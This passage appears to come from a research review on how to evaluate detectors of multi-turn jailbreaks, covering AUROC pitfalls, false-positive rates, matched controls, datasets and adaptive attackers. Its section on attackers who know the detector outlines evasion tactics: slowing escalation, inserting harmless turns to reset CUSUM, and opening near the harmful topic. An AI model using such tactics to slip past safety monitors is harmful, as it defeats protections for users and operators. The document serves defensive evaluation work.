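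PsychoPass also had no harmless conversations in its data, so it predicted which attacks would succeed rather than which conversations were attacks. A perfect attack detector would give all 7,525 conversations the same high score, so its AUROC on this task would be 0.5. Llama Guard flagged few of the two-turn openings, but its AUROC would have been about the same if it had flagged all of them. The table therefore can't show that geometry detects attacks better.

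The six-turn rule also removed most of the successful attacks, leaving only the slowest, about 640 out of 5,240. It is still unknown whether the first two turns reveal anything about a typical success, which takes about three turns.

### When the harmless conversations are too easy

Sheta and colleagues' study of GradSafe did include harmless conversations, and its results depended heavily on which ones it used. GradSafe scores each window of user messages by comparing the parameter change the window would cause with a stored average for unsafe prompts. The conversation's score is the highest of its window scores.

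The detector's AUROC was 0.98 on the synthetic harmless set but 0.76 on the 2,000 real chats from WildChat. The synthetic set consisted of 183 chats written by Gemini 2.5 Pro about subjects such as cooking and travel, most with only two turns. The WildChat set had more realistic content and also the same mix of lengths as the attacks, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Length matters for this detector because the highest of many window scores tends to be higher than the highest of two.

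Moving from synthetic to real chats affected the alarm threshold more than the AUROC. The threshold that flagged only 8.7% of the synthetic chats flagged more than 90% of the real ones. Even the best setting, with windows of one user turn, caught only 51% of the human-written attacks at a threshold that flagged 10% of real chats.

The next table gives the AUROC against the real chats for two kinds of attack and two target models.

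| User turns scored together | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 | Human attacks, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Besides dilution and the missing replies, Sheta and colleagues give two reasons for the failure on Crescendo. Its messages use neutral, formal language, without the commands and jailbreak phrases that the stored average reflects. Real harmless chats often contain emotional or sensitive material that produces a stronger signal. Dilution doesn't explain the results on Qwen, where scoring all the turns together worked best and every setting was close to chance.

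None of the three attempted repairs improved on the original. One subtracted the effect of the surrounding context, another removed directions typical of harmless chats, and the third built the stored average from multi-turn attacks.

Small decisions about the data can change the scores too. Of the 200 Crescendo runs, 51 crashed and left only the original harmful request as a single prompt. Sheta and colleagues excluded these runs from their main results. Including them would have raised the AUROC for one-turn windows from 0.50 to 0.59 without any improvement in detecting gradual attacks. Sheta and colleagues also found jailbreak templates among the "harmless" WildChat conversations and left them in, so some of the detections counted as false alarms were probably correct.

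Other detectors benefit from memory. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector called JDPI on each user turn alone and on all the user's messages so far. With the history, its false-positive rate fell from 51% to 22%, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 6.3% to 4.2%. The percentages imply that the test included only 82 harmless conversations, so the 22% rate has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Still, memory had opposite effects on JDPI and GradSafe, so measuring its value requires comparing the same detector with and without it.

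### Why the false-positive rate has to be low

If 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 conversations contain 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless chats. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 80 of the attacks and wrongly flags 999 chats. Only 80 of its 1,079 alarms, or about 7%, are real. In general:

precision = recall × attack share ÷ [recall × attack share + false-positive rate × (1 − attack share)]

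With the same recall and share of attacks, the false-positive rate has this effect:

| False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 44% |
| 0.01% | 89% |

The hierarchical detector of Hu and colleagues had a precision of 95.9% on a test in which 42% of the conversations were attacks. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 3%.

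AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it averages over all false-positive rates, including ones that nobody would accept. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals on twelve families of single-prompt jailbreaks. On Llama-3, the MTK detector had a mean AUROC of 0.962 but caught only 17% of attacks when the threshold allowed 1% false positives. A simple linear classifier had a lower AUROC, 0.938, but caught 42%, the best result for any of the four detectors on any model.

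Allowing a slightly higher false-positive rate can also greatly increase recall. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, MTK's recall rose from 11% to 100% as its false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. Recall is therefore not a fair comparison between a detector tested at a 5% false-positive rate and one tested at 8%.

Tehabsim and colleagues found the same problem with thresholds as Sheta and colleagues did. When they set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from a tidy collection of instructions, MTK flagged 12% to 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model.

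Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless chats. In a sample of 2,000, a detector with a true rate of 1% raises about 20 false alarms, and the 95% margin of error is roughly 0.4 percentage points. At a true rate of 0.1%, it raises about two, which is too few for a useful estimate.

### A comparison that isolates the mathematics

A fair test starts by pairing every attack with a harmless conversation that has the same topic and number of turns. For example, a vet and an attacker might both gradually work up to asking about the lethal dose of a drug. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) matched harmless conversations to attacks by topic so that a detector couldn't rely on the topic to tell them apart.

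The attack and the harmless conversation in each pair should also come from the same kind of writer. In the benchmark of Hu and colleagues, most harmless conversations come from general chat collections and most attacks from collections of attacks, so a classifier can raise its score by recognizing the source. For example, one of the attack collections, Red Queen, contains only five-turn conversations.

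Every detector should receive the same vectors, from the same encoder, for both the user's messages and the replies. The training examples should be the same too. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the MTK method unchanged but replaced 200 of its 800 stored malicious examples with prompts resembling one family of attacks. On Llama-3, recall for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven fell from 79% to 73%.

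The following detectors would then separate the possible explanations for a good score.

| Detector | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Number of turns only | Did the matching remove the effect of length? |
| Highest single-turn score | Is memory needed? |
| Distance from the first turn | Is plain drift enough? |
| CUSUM on the single-turn scores | Is adding up weak suspicion enough? |
| Classifier that reads the full history | How much can a detector learn from the whole text? |
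| Sheaf with identity maps | Does the choice of comparisons help? |
| Sheaf with learned maps | Does choosing which features to compare help? |
| Sheaf with shuffled maps | Does it matter which map belongs to which edge? |

The detector that uses only the number of turns should have an AUROC close to 0.5. If it doesn't, the matching has failed and the other scores are unreliable.

The sheaf versions need separate training runs. The holonomy experiments by Grover and Bourgerie showed that swapping the maps after training reveals only whether a network uses them, not whether it could have learned to do as well without them.

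Learned maps also make a detector larger. A matrix that reduces an embedding of 768 numbers to 64 features has 49,152 weights, and an edge can have a different matrix at each end. The comparison should therefore include an ordinary classifier that takes pairs of turns and has the same number of weights. If that classifier does equally well, the learned maps' advantage over identity maps came from the extra weights.

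The test of cycles needs its own control because adding a link that closes a loop also adds a comparison. Suppose a judge model estimates how much more severe each turn is than the one before, and separately estimates how much more severe the last turn is than the first. Let a be the sum of the step-by-step changes and b the estimated overall change. The loop error is a − b, which is zero if the judge is consistent.

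One detector should receive only b, and another should receive b and the loop error. If they catch the same attacks, the loop error adds nothing to a comparison with the start. If the second does better, sheaf theory will have led to a useful feature, but an ordinary classifier that receives a and b has the same information, because the loop error is the difference between a and b.

### Thresholds, timing and cost

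The researchers should set each detector's threshold on a separate sample of real chats so that 1% of conversations trigger at least one alarm. They can then compare the detectors' recall on the attacks. A rate of 0.1% would be closer to what a large service needs, if the sample is big enough to measure it.

Each detector should score the conversation after every turn, using only what has happened so far. Yan and colleagues measure timing by the detection lead, the number of turns between the alarm and the first reply that fulfils the harmful request. On three benchmarks, SafeDream's average lead was 1.06 to 1.20 turns, compared with 0.31 to 0.55 for TARS, the next best. But SafeDream also had a higher false-positive rate than TARS on all three, at 6.6% to 8.0% compared with 4.2% to 5.9%. A detector that raises alarms more readily will usually raise them earlier, so part of SafeDream's lead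 may come from its threshold.

An average lead can also hide missed attacks if it includes only the attacks that a detector caught. For example, one detector might raise the alarm two turns before the harmful reply in 50 of 100 attacks and miss the rest, while another raises it one turn before in 90. The first has the longer average lead, but the second prevents 40 more harmful replies. The share of attacks caught before the harmful reply is therefore a better main measure than the average lead.

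The amount of compute detectors use can differ by large factors. In a 20-turn conversation, comparing each turn with the next takes 19 comparisons, also comparing each later turn with the first brings the total to 37, and comparing all pairs takes 190. If a judge model makes each comparison, the simpler baselines should get the same number of model calls. A full-history classifier could use them to read the conversation several times and average its verdicts.

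The choice of random seed also affects results. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 random seeds per model and compared the results with those from the developers' published seeds. The published seed ranked first by mean AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. They don't speculate about how the developers chose the seeds, but a new comparison should report the average over many seeds.

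The number of attacks limits how small a difference the test can detect. With 500 attacks and independent samples, the difference between 80% and 85% recall is only about twice its standard error. With 100 attacks, the same difference is smaller than one standard error. Running both detectors on the same conversations makes small differences easier to detect, because researchers can then look only at the cases where the two disagree.

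### Attackers who know the detector

Neither the GradSafe study nor *Beyond AUROC* tested attackers who adapt to the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues note earlier work showing that such attackers can evade monitors that read a model's internal states. A detector that depends on the shape of a conversation is an obvious target, since a user controls the pace and order of the messages.

The comparison should therefore include a second round in which attackers receive a description of each detector, see its score after every turn and have the same number of attempts against each. They could slow the escalation to lower the energy between neighbouring turns, which falls as D²/n, or insert harmless turns to reset CUSUM. They could also open with an innocent question close to the harmful subject to evade a detector that compares later turns with the start.

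Slower attacks are longer, so the harmless conversations matched with them have to be longer too. Otherwise the second round would bring back the length effect that the matching removed. The attackers must also still obtain the harmful content, because evading the detector by giving up on that content isn't a successful attack.

### What would count for and against each claim

Researchers should decide before the test how large a gain would matter, for example five percentage points of recall at the same false-positive rate. A tie counts against a claim of improvement only if the test was precise enough to rule out a gain of that size.

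| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory helps | The same encoder catches more attacks with earlier turns than without them | No gain, even on gradual attacks |
| A sheaf adds something to plain drift | It beats distance from the start on matched pairs | Distance from the start does as well |
| Learned maps are useful | They beat identity maps and an equally large pair classifier | Either control does as well |
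| The placement of the maps matters | A version trained with shuffled maps does worse | The shuffled version does as well |
| Gluing failures reveal manipulation | The loop error improves a detector that already has b | The gain is absent, or disappears on new attack methods |
| Contextuality reveals manipulation | The corrected measure adds to a simple record of how far the judge's answers shift | The shifts alone do as well with the same number of calls |
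| The advantage survives adaptation | It remains when attackers can see the score | Attackers remove it at little cost |

A sheaf detector could outperform the distance-from-the-start detector and still do worse than the full-history classifier. It might still be worth using if it needed much less compute, or if reviewers could use its edges to decide where to look. Both of these advantages would have to be measured separately from detection performance.

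Contextuality is the hardest to test because it requires so many judge calls. A first experiment could use a few dozen saved transcripts, half of them attacks, to test whether the measure separates the attacks from the other transcripts at all.

### Suitable datasets

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known human-written collection, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), which contains 537 conversations and 2,912 prompts. Experienced testers had up to 30 minutes per attempt on most tasks, and reviewers checked the results. Each conversation is labeled with its main tactic and includes notes by the person who wrote it. Human attacks are worth including alongside automated ones because, as GradSafe's results on Crescendo show, a detector can respond very differently to the two.

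MHJ has several gaps:

- It contains only successful attacks, so it can't show how a detector treats failed attempts.
- Li and colleagues removed the models' replies. Anyone who needs replies has to generate new ones, and the next human message may no longer fit them.
- They also removed many conversations about biological, chemical and computer security, where missed attacks could do the most damage.
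- Only 109 conversations, about 20%, use the tactic that builds up a harmful request from harmless-looking turns. Another 146 are labelled as direct requests.
- It has no harmless conversations.

*Conf-Guard* combined human-written attacks with real harmless chats from WildChat. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate the missing replies. With thresholds set to stop 5% of harmless conversations, 19.8% of the attacks still succeeded against their best combination of scores. When language models wrote the attacks, the figure was 3.8% for one pair of GPT models and 10.1% for a pair of Gemini models. The harmless conversations also differed between these tests, so the human attacks may not account for the whole gap. But a test that used only synthetic data would have made the system look much safer.

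Zhang and colleagues knew of no existing dataset that combined attacks, harmless conversations and a label for each turn showing whether the user's request or the model's reply was harmful, so they built an automated attacker with 13 strategies. A timing test needs such labels to determine whether an alarm came too late.

Automated collections are larger and include more gradual attacks. *TRACE* has 2,400 ordinary conversations and 4,000 attacks generated by five methods, including Crescendo. It also has conversations that escalate towards a sensitive but harmless question. These are close to the partners a matched test needs, but they contain at most three turns before the final question, so longer attacks would need new partners. Yan and colleagues used three other collections: XGuard-Train, with about 30,000 conversations; SafeDialBench, with 4,000 in two languages; and SafeMTData, with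 1,700 that average nearly nine turns.

Some multi-turn data don't require a detector to follow a conversation. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) built 579 attacks from sentences in single prompts and tested them alongside 10,000 WildChat conversations. Many of the turns contain an obvious injected instruction, so adding up per-turn scores should work well. According to the paper, its text-matching method can't detect a gradual change of topic, and no public dataset of multi-turn prompt injections existed, which leaves a gap in the data for testing agents.

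Public data become less useful once developers have trained on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one guard model had 91% accuracy on public benchmark prompts and 24% on new ones. The new prompts were also subtler, with plausible professional reasons for the request, so prior training on the public prompts may explain only part of the difference.

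Hu and colleagues removed a test conversation if it matched a training conversation as a whole, shared its first or last user message, or began or ended with the same two or more turns. This catches copied text, but not a new conversation that follows the same plan as a training conversation. To test for that, researchers would have to leave entire attack methods out of the training data and commission new human attacks that no developer has seen.
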